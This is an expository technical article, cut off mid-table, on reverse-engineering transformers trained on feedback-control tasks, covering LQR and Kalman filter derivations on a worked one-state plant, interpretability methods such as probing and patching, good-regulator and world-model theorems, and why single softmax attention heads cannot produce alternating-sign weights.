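# Reverse-engineering transformers trained on control tasks: how they represent state, dynamics and feedback

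## Feedback control, transformers and the aim of reverse-engineering

Feedback control means steering a system by measuring what it does and choosing the next action accordingly. A thermostat does this for a furnace and an autopilot for an aircraft. Engineers have traditionally derived the rule for choosing actions from the system's equations of motion. More recently, researchers have used examples to train transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, to produce the actions or to predict how the system will move.

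Reverse-engineering a transformer trained on a control task means trying to recover the rule it follows, which nobody wrote down and which cannot be read directly from its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a complicated binary program back into readable source code. Control is a good place to try it because the best possible control rule is known for simple systems, so a researcher can work out what the network ought to compute before looking inside it.

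### Plant, state and feedback

One example of a control task is balancing a pole hinged on a cart, using a motor that pushes the cart along a track. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Its state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of turning. These four numbers and the future pushes are enough to predict the motion, without any earlier history. Sensors supply measurements, the motor's push is the action, and the feedback law is the rule that turns the state, or past measurements, into the next action.

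Sensors rarely measure the whole state. For example, they may give the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. A pole leaning two degrees to the right may be falling or swinging back up, and the two cases require different pushes. This problem is called partial observation, and controllers usually handle it by remembering past measurements. Two successive angles give a rough velocity. More generally, reconstructing a hidden state from several successive measurements is called delay embedding.

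Peet's *Control Systems* defines an open-loop controller as one with actuation but no measurement, and a closed-loop controller as one that also uses sensors. A pre-recorded sequence of pushes will not keep a pole upright for long, because any small disturbance grows and nothing counters it. The same terms describe ways of testing a trained model. In an open-loop test, the researcher scores the model on recorded data, which its outputs cannot alter. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect the data it receives next, so small errors can compound.

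### The linear plant and its optimal controller

Most of the exact theory concerns linear plants with Gaussian noise:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + d(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the state, u the action and y the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state evolves without control, B how the action affects the state, and C which parts of the state the sensors measure. The terms d and v are independent random disturbances. A cart and pole obey nonlinear equations, but near the upright position the sine of the angle is almost equal to the angle, so the linear form is a fair approximation. The controller should keep the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu as small as possible, where Q sets how heavily deviations of the state from zero are penalized and R does the same for control effort.

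An example with one state variable is enough to show how the parts of a control problem work together. The example, which we call the numerical plant, has A = 1.2 and B = C = 1, with both penalty weights and both noise variances equal to 1. Without control, its state grows by 20% at every step, from 1 to about 6.2 in ten steps, much as a pole falls faster the further it leans.

Suppose for a moment that the controller receives the exact state. Apart from a constant due to the noise, the future cost of starting at x has the form P x² for some number P. The best action then minimises x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = 1.2P/(1 + P). Putting that action back into the expression must return P x², which yields the Riccati equation

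P = 1 + 1.44 P/(1 + P), or P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0.

Its positive root is P = 1.952, so K = 0.794. This feedback law is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, and K is its gain. With several states, the same argument gives K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Under LQR, the numerical plant's factor falls from 1.2 to 1.2 − 0.794 = 0.406, and a state of 1 shrinks to about 0.01 in five steps without noise. A gain of 1.2 would remove the whole deviation in one step, but the optimal gain is smaller because the objective weights effort and error equally. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 would stabilise the plant, so a network's success in stabilising it is very little evidence of which rule the network uses.

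In practice the controller has only noisy measurements. The Kalman filter turns them into a running estimate x̂ of the state:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C x̂(t))

The first two terms use the law of motion to predict the new state from the old estimate. The last term corrects this prediction by adding the difference between the actual and expected measurements, multiplied by the filter gain L. A larger L gives the measurement more influence relative to the model. The best L depends on Σ, the variance of the estimation error, which solves its own Riccati equation. *Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) Controllers and Kalman Filters* (Todorov, 2014) compares the control and filtering problems. They are related by duality, meaning that the control equations become the filter equations when A is transposed, B is replaced by Cᵀ, and the two penalty weights are replaced by the two noise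 covariances. For the numerical plant, all the exchanged quantities equal 1, so the filter has the same solution as the controller, with Σ = 1.952 and L = 0.794.

A linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller applies the LQR gain to the filter's estimate, u = −K x̂. If the estimate is 0 and the sensor then reads 1, the new estimate is 0.794 and the next action is −0.794 × 0.794, or −0.63. This combination is optimal, a result called the separation principle. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) describes the method as estimating the state while ignoring the control problem, then using the estimate as if it were the actual state. The LQR gain does not depend on the noise, and the filter gain does not depend on the weights in the LQR objective. The two problems separate because an action shifts the true state and the estimate by the same amount,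 Bu, so it does not affect the error between them.

| Numerical plant | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Factor per step without control | A | 1.2 |
| Solution of the control Riccati equation | P | 1.952 |
| LQR gain | K | 0.794 |
| Factor per step under LQR | A − BK | 0.406 |
| Variance of the estimation error | Σ | 1.952 |
| Kalman filter gain | L | 0.794 |
| Average cost with the exact state | | 1.95 |
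| Average cost with noisy measurements | | 5.58 |

Nearly two thirds of the cost in the last row comes from not knowing the state. Some of that depends on when the controller uses each measurement. The formulas above follow *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues, 2026), where the controller chooses each action before it processes the current measurement. Under Stanford's convention, the action can use that measurement, which changes the filter gain to 0.661 and the average cost to 3.18 for the same plant. Anyone comparing a number found in a network with a textbook gain has to check which convention the training data followed.

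Because the two gains are equal, a factor of 0.794 found while reverse-engineering a network could be either one. Changing the sensor noise distinguishes them. If its variance rises from 1 to 10, the filter gain drops to 0.488 while the LQR gain stays at 0.794.

The separation principle characterizes the optimal action but doesn't determine how a machine computes it. Multiplying the LQR gain into the filter gives a single list of weights on past measurements, which produces the action without computing the estimate x̂ along the way. A network could compute x̂ first or apply these weights directly, and its actions would be identical.

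### The parts of a transformer

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of text in a language model but can come from measurements when the network is applied to a plant. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) studies single-layer models of this second kind. The network's context is a window of the most recent measurements. A learned matrix turns each measurement into a token, and an optional learned vector marks its position in the window. AL-Sunni and colleagues use the 20 most recent measurements and attach to each a description of the prices and noise levels, because the right action also depends on those.

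Attention combines information across tokens. The network uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token. It multiplies the newest token's query with the key of each token in the window to get one score per token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under these weights. If the three values are 3, 2 and 1, the output is about 2.6, and it would stay between 1 and 3 whatever the scores were. Another learned matrix can then rescale the average or flip its sign. Because the scores depend on the data, the weights can change from one window to the next, whereas a Kalman filter with a settled gain weights its measurements the same way in every window.

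One such unit is called an attention head. A layer usually has several and adds their outputs. After attention comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP processes each token separately, so only attention lets a measurement from five steps ago affect what the network computes at the newest token. Duthé and colleagues describe attention as gathering the history and the MLP as able to approximate a nonlinear step of the motion.

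In the standard design each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token, the residual stream. After the last layer this vector equals the original token plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added:

h(final) = h(0) + sum of all attention outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The sum is convenient for analysis because a researcher can remove or replace one term and recompute the rest. But Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. Similarly, any invertible change of coordinates for a plant's state (a similarity transformation) preserves the relation between actions and measurements. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of the stream to hold the pole's velocity. If the velocity is there, it may lie along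 any direction or be mixed with other quantities.

Published controllers do not always follow the standard design. In the network of AL-Sunni and colleagues, four transformer blocks run in parallel on the same tokens, and one linear map turns their combined outputs into the action. No block can use another's output, so the network cannot estimate the state in one block and apply the gain to that estimate in another.

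### Predicting a plant and controlling it

The models of Duthé and colleagues learn to predict the next measurement of uncontrolled systems, whereas the network of AL-Sunni and colleagues learns to output an action. It trains on simulated plants under LQG control, with a penalty for the difference between its action and the LQG controller's. When the network controls a plant, its earlier actions affect the measurements in its input window. AL-Sunni and colleagues report how close its running cost comes to the optimum but do not examine its activations, the internal vectors it computes.

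On the numerical plant, a network trained to predict and one trained to control are nearly interchangeable. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the next measurement given the past ones, which for this plant is the Kalman estimate x̂. The optimal action is −0.794 x̂, so the outputs of a perfect predictor and a perfect controller would differ by a constant factor.

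The predictor and the controller no longer resemble each other in the cart-pole task. The best predictor of position and angle must output two numbers and does not need the weighting matrices Q and R or any gain. The controller must output one number, a fixed combination of four estimates, and could in principle compute it without representing the four separately. So a velocity signal inside a predictor is only weak evidence that a controller contains one, and it is no evidence of a feedback law. This matters because most of the work that looks for states and laws of motion inside transformers has used predictors.

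### Probes, ablation and patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between behavioural and mechanistic study. Behavioural study treats a model as a black box and records its inputs and outputs, while mechanistic study examines the computation in between. Prediction error and closed-loop cost are both behavioural measures.

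The cheapest way to look inside is a probe. The researcher records activations h while a simulator supplies the true value of some quantity, such as the pole's velocity, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one:

predicted quantity = W h + b

If the fit holds up on new data, the quantity is decodable from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses it. A poor fit does not show that the information is absent either, since the probe may be too simple. They recommend comparing the results with those of probes on random representations and with control tasks, in which the labels are random and a good score can only reflect the probe's capacity.

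Control tasks add other ways for probes to mislead. The input already contains the measurements, so a probe with access to several tokens can subtract two angles and find a velocity that the network never computed. A baseline probe on the raw window guards against this. Feedback also ties the state to the action. On the numerical plant under LQG control, the action is −0.794x̂, so a probe could recover x̂ perfectly from an activation that held only the upcoming action. Recovering x̂ therefore doesn't show that the network represents a state estimate separately from its output.

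Interventions change an activation and observe what happens to the output. In ablation, the researcher replaces it with zero or with its average value. If control gets worse, the component mattered for the behaviour. If nothing changes, the result is harder to read, because another part of the network may carry the same information. A narrower version, amnesic probing, removes only the direction that a probe has found:

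h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the probe's weight vector. It tests whether the decodable information has any effect, though the removal can be incomplete or can damage other information along the same direction.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For a pole-balancing network, one might choose two windows that end at the same angle, with the pole falling in the first and rising in the second. If copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the motor push as though the pole were falling, the network uses information in that activation about the direction of motion. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it depends on choosing the right layer and token, and it may not reveal the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the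 variation in that behaviour.

### Starting from first principles

Patching shows that an output changes, and theory can predict by how much it should change. First-principles analysis combines the two by deriving in advance what a network should compute and then checking for it. The derivation can start from three places.

The plant's equations give the most exact predictions. If a direction in a controller for the numerical plant holds the estimate x̂, raising the estimate by 1 there should change the action by −0.794. If the network was trained with ten times the sensor noise variance, a surprise of 1 should move its estimate by 0.488 instead of 0.794, while the step from estimate to action stays the same. A network that fits the first prediction but not the second has probably not kept estimation and control separate.

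The architecture, by contrast, mostly limits what a transformer can compute. Duthé and colleagues use the fact that softmax weights cannot be negative to derive limits on the linear motions that a single attention head can reproduce. These limits hold for all parameter values, so they do not depend on training.

One can derive from the training objective which computation would minimise the loss. For squared prediction error on a linear Gaussian plant, that computation is the Kalman filter. An imitation loss determines the computation less fully. AL-Sunni and colleagues use a loss that compares the network's actions with the expert's along the expert's trajectories, and they call it a surrogate for the closed-loop cost. This loss does not constrain the network's behaviour in situations the expert never encounters.

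All three derivations describe an ideal. Training may not reach it, or may produce a network that computes the same outputs in a different way. In 2025, Duthé and colleagues judged that the connections between transformers and the first principles of dynamical systems theory were not yet firmly established, and their own analysis covers only a single layer.

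## What theory says a successful controller must contain

Several theorists have argued that a controller can succeed only if it contains a model of what it controls. If they are right, researchers who reverse-engineer a well-trained controller know in advance that it contains one. But the theorists use "model" to mean quite different things, from a rule that assigns an action to each state to a full table of transition probabilities. A theorem's prediction about a transformer depends largely on which kind of model the theorem concerns.

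### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument is that of Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their setting, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

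which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

In their proof, they suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes answers s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single response for each s and discard the others without changing the outcome. The regulator is then a function from the system's events to its own actions, and is a "model" in that sense. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

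A function from states to actions is a feedback law. The LQR rule u = −0.794x would therefore qualify as a model, and the theorem mainly establishes that an optimal controller doesn't need to randomise. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function may even be constant. Suppose a machine has a brake that stops it from any speed. A regulator that always applies the brake achieves zero entropy and counts as a model of the machine, although its action carries no information about the speed. Entropy is also an odd measure of success in control, because a controller that always lets a pole fall flat on the track gets a perfect score.

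Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the theorem's proof assumes the regulator observes the exact state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth then looks for conditions that would force a regulator to hold a model in the ordinary sense. In the repaired version, the data arrive in two parts, and the regulator has to summarise the first before it sees the second, which also determines the decision it faces. Suppose the regulator stores no more information than it needs to choose well, and the possible decisions are so varied that any difference in belief about the state would change the best choice in at least one of them. The optimal summary is then equivalent to the probability distribution of the state given the first part of the data.

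For the numerical plant, this distribution is a Gaussian centred on the Kalman estimate x̂, so by this argument, the controller's memory should contain that estimate. The conditions fit a recurrent controller, which carries a small memory from step to step, better than they fit a transformer. A transformer receives the whole window of raw measurements at every step, so it does not have to summarise them in advance.

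### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear plants in the 1970s. As *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) explains, exact regulation of an uncertain plant requires the controller to include a model of the external signals, such as disturbances, but not necessarily of the plant itself.

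A constant disturbance shows how this works. Take the numerical plant without noise and add a constant push w:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w

Under u = −0.794x, the state settles where x = 0.406x + w, which is at x = 1.68w. A larger gain K reduces this offset to w/(K − 0.2), but K has to stay below 2.2 for stability, so the offset never falls below half of w. Holding the state at exactly zero takes an action of −w. A controller that sees only the current state gives the same action at x = 0 whatever w is, so it can be right for one value of w at most. It needs a memory, and the usual one is an integrator, a running sum of past errors:

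q(t+1) = q(t) + x(t)

u(t) = −0.794 x(t) − 0.1 q(t)

The sum stops changing only when x is zero. This loop is stable, and for w = 1 the sum settles at 10, where it contributes the required action of −1. With no error, the integrator follows the same law as a constant disturbance, q(t+1) = q(t), and this shared law is the internal model. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) gives the integral term of the PID controller, the standard industrial design, as the most common example.

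The same reasoning gives a prediction for transformers. A network that acts on its 20 most recent measurements and nothing else cannot reject a constant disturbance exactly. Once all 20 measurements are zero, the window is the same for every w, and so is the action. The difficulty disappears if the window also includes the network's own past actions, because the controller above is equivalent to

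u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.794 x(t) + 0.694 x(t−1).

Such a network only has to copy its last action and correct it. The context then holds the memory of w, so no activation has to carry it from one step to the next.

The integrator contains no information about the plant, including the factor 1.2, so the principle gives no reason to expect a law of motion inside a controller. The principle also requires more of the controller as the disturbance gets more complicated. A constant has no parameters to get wrong, but a controller that cancels a sinusoid has to reproduce its frequency. Sepulchre and colleagues consider such exact calibration unrealistic in practice. Ruffini (2025) writes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that comparable guarantees for nonlinear plants are not generally available without further structural assumptions.

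*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates the principle for general discrete systems and identifies four assumptions behind it. One is that the controller stops responding to the plant once the system has reached its target. Noise can break this assumption. For example, an LQG controller on the numerical plant keeps correcting its estimate for as long as it runs. Another assumption is that each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the whole closed loop, including itself.

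### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) do without these assumptions, but they conclude only that an observer can interpret any good regulator as holding beliefs about its environment. Let c be the controller's internal state and x the plant's. The observer decides which pairs (c, x) are acceptable, and the controller is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable pairs that the closed loop never leaves. The observer can then define the controller's belief when its state is c as all the plant states paired with c in that set. The paper proves that these beliefs change consistently: after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every plant state that the old belief and the reading allow.

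A controller can store the latest exact reading c of the noiseless numerical plant and output −0.794c. The loop never leaves the set of pairs (c, x) with c = x and |x| ≤ 1, so the observer may describe the controller as certain that the state is c. The observer may also describe it as expecting the next state to be 1.2c + u, but the factor 1.2 comes from the observer's description of the plant, and the only factor in the controller is −0.794.

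Virgo and colleagues make a similar point with a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it under the theorem never changes. They accept this as a trivial model and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Controllers lie somewhere between the two, but the theorem does not determine where, so it is a weak guide to what probing a controller might reveal.

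Ruffini replaces belief with shared information. In this framework, a regulator is good if it makes the system's output more compressible than it would be with the regulator off. If the regulator and system share less information than this gain in compressibility, each bit of shortfall roughly halves the plausibility of the pair as an explanation of the output. Ruffini does not claim that the regulator must contain a copy of the system's dynamics, which would be a stricter requirement than sharing information.

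### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues define a model as a table of numbers that one can check, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. The agent receives the state and a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or several such sequences of which the agent must complete any one. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

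A researcher can extract a transition probability by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose action a in state s leads to s′ with probability 0.3, which the researcher doesn't know. The agent must repeatedly return to s and take action a, 20 times in total. It wins the first bet if s′ follows at most r times and the second if s′ follows more than r times. Each bet requires a different opening action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. When r = 5, the first bet succeeds with probability 0.416 and the second with probability 0.584. When r = 6, the probabilities are 0.608 and 0.392. An optimal agent therefore switches from the second bet to the first at r = 6, and the researcher recovers the transition probability as 6/20 = 0.3.

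An imperfect agent blurs the switching point. With a failure rate of 0.3, it may choose wrongly at r = 5, because 0.416 is more than 70% of 0.584. It cannot choose wrongly at r = 4 or r = 6, where the gap is too wide. The estimate is then either 0.25 or 0.30. For a true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| Largest possible error for p = 0.3 | n = 21 | n = 201 | n = 2001 |
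|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| Failure rate 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate on goals of depth 2001 reveals about as much about the transition probabilities as a far more reliable agent at depth 201. For a rare transition with p = 0.001, however, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 201 give an error bound of 0.003. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can narrow down the probabilities from the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the next state, even if that agent is optimal.

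They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, at least in small environments. All of the evidence came from the agents' choices, not their activations.

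The procedure assumes that the researcher can read the policy exactly. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is an open question how many sampled actions would be enough for a related theorem on causal models.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the original assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state. Recovery still works for agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets already achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices carry no information. Recovery also works when the agent cannot see the full state, even if all states look alike to it. This is possible because the bets concern the true states, and an agent can carry them out optimally by moving at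 random after its first action. It needs knowledge only to choose the bet, and may never find out that it has won.

The result changes if the goals are about observations instead. When every state produces the same observation, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so no procedure can recover them. Cifuentes leaves open what one can recover between these extremes.

Hardly any real agent satisfies a single failure rate across all goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent acting only on the current state and the goal cannot keep such a guarantee at every depth unless it is optimal. The paper therefore certifies transitions one at a time. For p = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 20, its error bound is 0.056, compared with 0.157 for the earlier bound, though part of the new bound does not shrink with depth. The certificate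 takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's behaviour agrees with known dynamics but cannot help discover unknown ones.

### One gain, many plants

These theorems apply to agents that take their goal as an input. Many controllers have a single fixed goal, and for them the numerical plant provides a counterexample. Lower its A from 1.2 to 1.0 and raise the state cost from 1 to 3.05, leaving B and the input cost at 1. The Riccati equation becomes

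P² − 3.05P − 3.05 = 0,

with positive root P = 3.844, and the gain, P/(1 + P), is still 0.794.

Any plant with A between about 0.8 and 1.47 produces the same gain K when the state cost is P − AK, where P = K/(A − K).

| A | State cost | LQR gain | Factor per step under LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 0.794 | 0.106 |
| 1.0 | 3.05 | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.794 | 0.406 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.794 | 0.606 |

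A network that outputs −0.794x is optimal for all four plants. Its weights, and its activations for a given x, are the same whichever plant it drives, so nothing inside it can be a correct model of one plant rather than another. An observer of the closed loop could tell the plants apart by how fast the state shrinks, but that difference comes from the plants, not the network.

If the state cost is known, one can work back from the gain to A. This fits Richens and colleagues' description of their theorem, in which a policy and its goal together determine the model. Here B must be known too, because a plant with A = 1.0, B = 0.466 and both costs equal to 1 also has a gain of 0.794. A second goal distinguishes this plant from the numerical plant. If the state cost rises to 10, the optimal gain becomes 1.10 for the numerical plant and 1.60 for the other. A controller that responds correctly to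 several costs must therefore treat the two plants differently.

The network of AL-Sunni and colleagues receives the cost-function weights along with the measurements, so a researcher could vary those weights and check whether the gain changes as the plant's equations require. The general-agents theorem does not strictly cover this network, since it assumes finitely many states. A network that imitates one fixed LQR controller cannot be tested this way.

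### From behaviour to activations

Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent must encode the model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. This is true only loosely. The recovery procedure pools the agent's answers to many goals, while each query only requires the network to work out which bet is likelier to succeed, so no single activation vector needs to contain a transition probability. They also make clear that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. And an agent may have learned the dynamics but plan too badly for the queries to reveal them, in which case a probe could still succeed.

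They are also wary of using interventions to prove that a model exists, because they think that expecting sensible behaviour after editing an internal state already assumes a causal model. This objection is weaker against first-principles analysis, which makes numerical predictions that a network can fail to match.

Two papers address the agent's internals more directly by studying what it must remember. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on suitable bets must remember enough to distinguish histories that imply different predictions. Bets with a threshold also reveal the predictions themselves, which fair bets generally do not, presumably because a choice at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label that tells the agent which task or environment it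 is in, so anything it knows about its surroundings must be in its memory.

In a recurrent controller, that memory is a vector that researchers can record. A transformer's context is itself a memory, and it distinguishes different histories without any computation because it contains them verbatim. The memory theorems therefore constrain a transformer only where information from the context has to pass through something narrower, such as the residual stream at the newest token after the last attention layer. Even there, a controller with a fixed goal needs to hold only its next action. Experiments on a trained network's activations are needed to determine whether it also holds an estimate of the state or a law of motion.

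## What attention can compute from past measurements

The LQG controller of the numerical plant is a Kalman filter followed by a gain, but a little algebra removes the estimate between them. Putting u = −0.794x̂ into the filter equation gives

x̂(t+1) = −0.387 x̂(t) + 0.794 y(t),

where −0.387 is A − BK − LC. Replacing each estimate by the one before it, again and again, leaves an action that depends only on measurements:

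u(t) = −0.630 y(t−1) + 0.244 y(t−2) − 0.094 y(t−3) + 0.037 y(t−4) − …

The signs alternate because the newest measurement is slightly out of date. A high reading at t−2 causes a push at t−1, but the reading at t−1 is taken too early to show the effect of that push, so the positive second weight compensates for the missing effect.

Whether a transformer can carry an estimate from step to step, apply these weights to a window of readings, or do both depends on its architecture. We can work out much of the answer before training.

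### How long the window has to be

AL-Sunni and colleagues derive the general form of this expansion. For a window of w + 1 measurements, the LQG action is

u(t) = −K Σ Fᵏ L y(t−1−k) − K Fʷ⁺¹ x̂(t−w−1), with F = A − BK − LC,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to w. The last term is the part of the action that the window cannot supply. For the numerical plant it shrinks by a factor of 0.387 with each added measurement, so with 20 measurements it is less than a hundred-millionth of the old estimate. Even short windows do well. Keeping only the first weight gives an average cost of 7.46, and keeping two gives 5.87, against 5.58 for the full controller.

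The remainder shrinks only if F is stable, and a stable closed loop does not guarantee that. Suppose the numerical plant had A = 2 instead of 1.2. Both gains become 1.618, and LQR multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step. But F is now −1.236, so the weights grow in magnitude with age, starting with −2.618, 3.236 and −4.000. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens for any A above about 1.8. For A = 2, once the start of the run has dropped out of the window, sensor readings alone leave at least 17% of the variance of the LQG action unexplained, however long the window is. A short window can still stabilise this plant, for example with u(t) = −1.333 y(t−1) + 0.296 y(t−2), but this rule is not a shortened LQG controller.

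Adding past actions to the window solves the problem. The remainder then depends on A − LC, which is always stable under the usual assumptions and equals 0.382 here. AL-Sunni and colleagues train their policy on measurements alone, without its past actions, and leave the comparison for future work.

### Why one softmax head cannot alternate signs

Attention looks like a natural way to apply weights to a window, but softmax restricts which weights it can apply. For scalar measurements, the output of one head is

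m (α₁ y(t−1) + α₂ y(t−2) + …),

where the attention weights α are positive and add up to one, and m is the product of the embedding, value and output matrices. Position vectors can add a bounded offset. Every measurement therefore gets a weight with the same sign as m. A wider network does not help, because its matrices still multiply out to a single number.

Letting the attention weights vary with the data does not help either, because the average still lies between the values, as *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (2025) states in a lemma. When the newest reading in a window is 1 and the older reading is 0, the LQG action is −0.630, so m has to be negative, but swapping the two readings changes the action to +0.244, so m has to be positive.

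The residual path partly removes this constraint. It adds the newest token to the output without going through softmax, so the weight on y(t−1) can be set independently of the others. A direct weight of −0.874 plus a head with m = 0.488 and equal attention to two readings gives the first two weights, −0.630 and 0.244, exactly. The weights on older readings must still share a sign, so this combination cannot also produce the next weight, −0.094.

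A second head removes the restriction entirely. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) proves that a pair of heads can reproduce any fixed list of signed weights exactly, by giving the positive weights to one head and the negative weights to the other and subtracting. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the construction adds a small constant ε to every entry of both lists, and the subtraction cancels it. Here is the calculation for the first three LQG weights with ε = 0.1:

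| | y(t−1) | y(t−2) | y(t−3) | Output factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the positive head | 0.184 | 0.632 | 0.184 | 0.544 |
| Attention in the negative head | 0.713 | 0.098 | 0.189 | −1.024 |
| Combined weight | −0.630 | 0.244 | −0.094 | |

Changing ε would change both attention patterns but not the combined weights. An attention map alone is therefore a poor guide to how a controller uses past measurements. To find out, one has to multiply each head's attention weights by its output factor and add the results across heads.

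Most transformers have several heads, and *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes the non-negativity of attention weights as a weak constraint in the standard design because later matrices can subtract. The constraint is mainly useful for making a precise prediction about small networks.

### Testing the prediction on oscillators

Duthé and colleagues tested it on a mass on a spring. They trained a single head, with no residual path or MLP, to predict the next displacement from the last two. The mass was 1 kg with light damping, released from 10 mm and sampled 25 times a second. The exact rule for such an oscillator is

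x(t+1) = 2r cos(ωΔt) x(t) − r² x(t−1),

where ω is the frequency in radians per second, Δt is the sampling interval and r is slightly less than one.

With a stiffness of 2000 N/m, the frequency is 7.12 Hz and both coefficients are negative, about −0.4 and −0.98. One head can represent these coefficients with attention weights of roughly 0.3 and 0.7 and an output factor of −1.4. The trained network reproduced the motion and its frequency peak. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, the frequency is 3.56 Hz and the coefficients have opposite signs, about 1.24 and −0.98. The network failed in this case, as predicted. Its output still looked like an oscillation, but it was too smooth and had no clear peak at the right frequency.

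Stiffness matters only because it affects how much of a cycle the oscillator completes between samples. The first coefficient changes sign when that fraction reaches a quarter, which happens at an oscillator frequency of 6.25 Hz when the sampling rate is 25 Hz. If the sampling rate were 50 Hz, the stiff spring would also need coefficients with mixed signs. Engineers usually sample a plant much faster than four times per cycle, so a single head would fail on most oscillating plants.

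A network with two heads reproduced the softer spring, with learned output factors of 1.087 and −1.244. Their signs are opposite, as the theory predicts, but this does not fully explain the network's success. The attention weights in each head add up to one, so the two effective coefficients must add up to 1.087 − 1.244 = −0.16, whereas the oscillator's coefficients add up to 0.26. The network must make up the difference by varying its attention weights with the data, or through value scalings that the published formula leaves out.

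Duthé and colleagues also trained predictors on two masses joined by springs, a plant with four state variables. Predictors given both displacements could recover both natural frequencies from three time steps. Those given only the first mass's displacement failed with three steps but succeeded with four, as delay embedding predicts, because the exact rule for one displacement needs four past values. If the sampling rate was again 25 Hz, that rule has practically no positive coefficients, which would explain why the sign restriction caused no trouble.

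### Attention as delay embedding

Attention only averages, so a nonlinear plant also requires an MLP. In their nonlinear experiments, Duthé and colleagues restored the residual path and the MLP. The MLP then receives

h = e + z,

where e is the newest token and z is the output of attention. They chose window lengths using Takens' theorem, which states that 2d + 1 successive measurements generically suffice to reconstruct a state moving on a d-dimensional surface.

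The first plant was the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a repeating cycle. The training data came from 1,500 starting points, and the test was a long run near the cycle. The transformer received five time steps, while the plain MLP received only the most recent.

| Mean squared error, one step ahead | Position and velocity measured | Position only |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on the newest measurement | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
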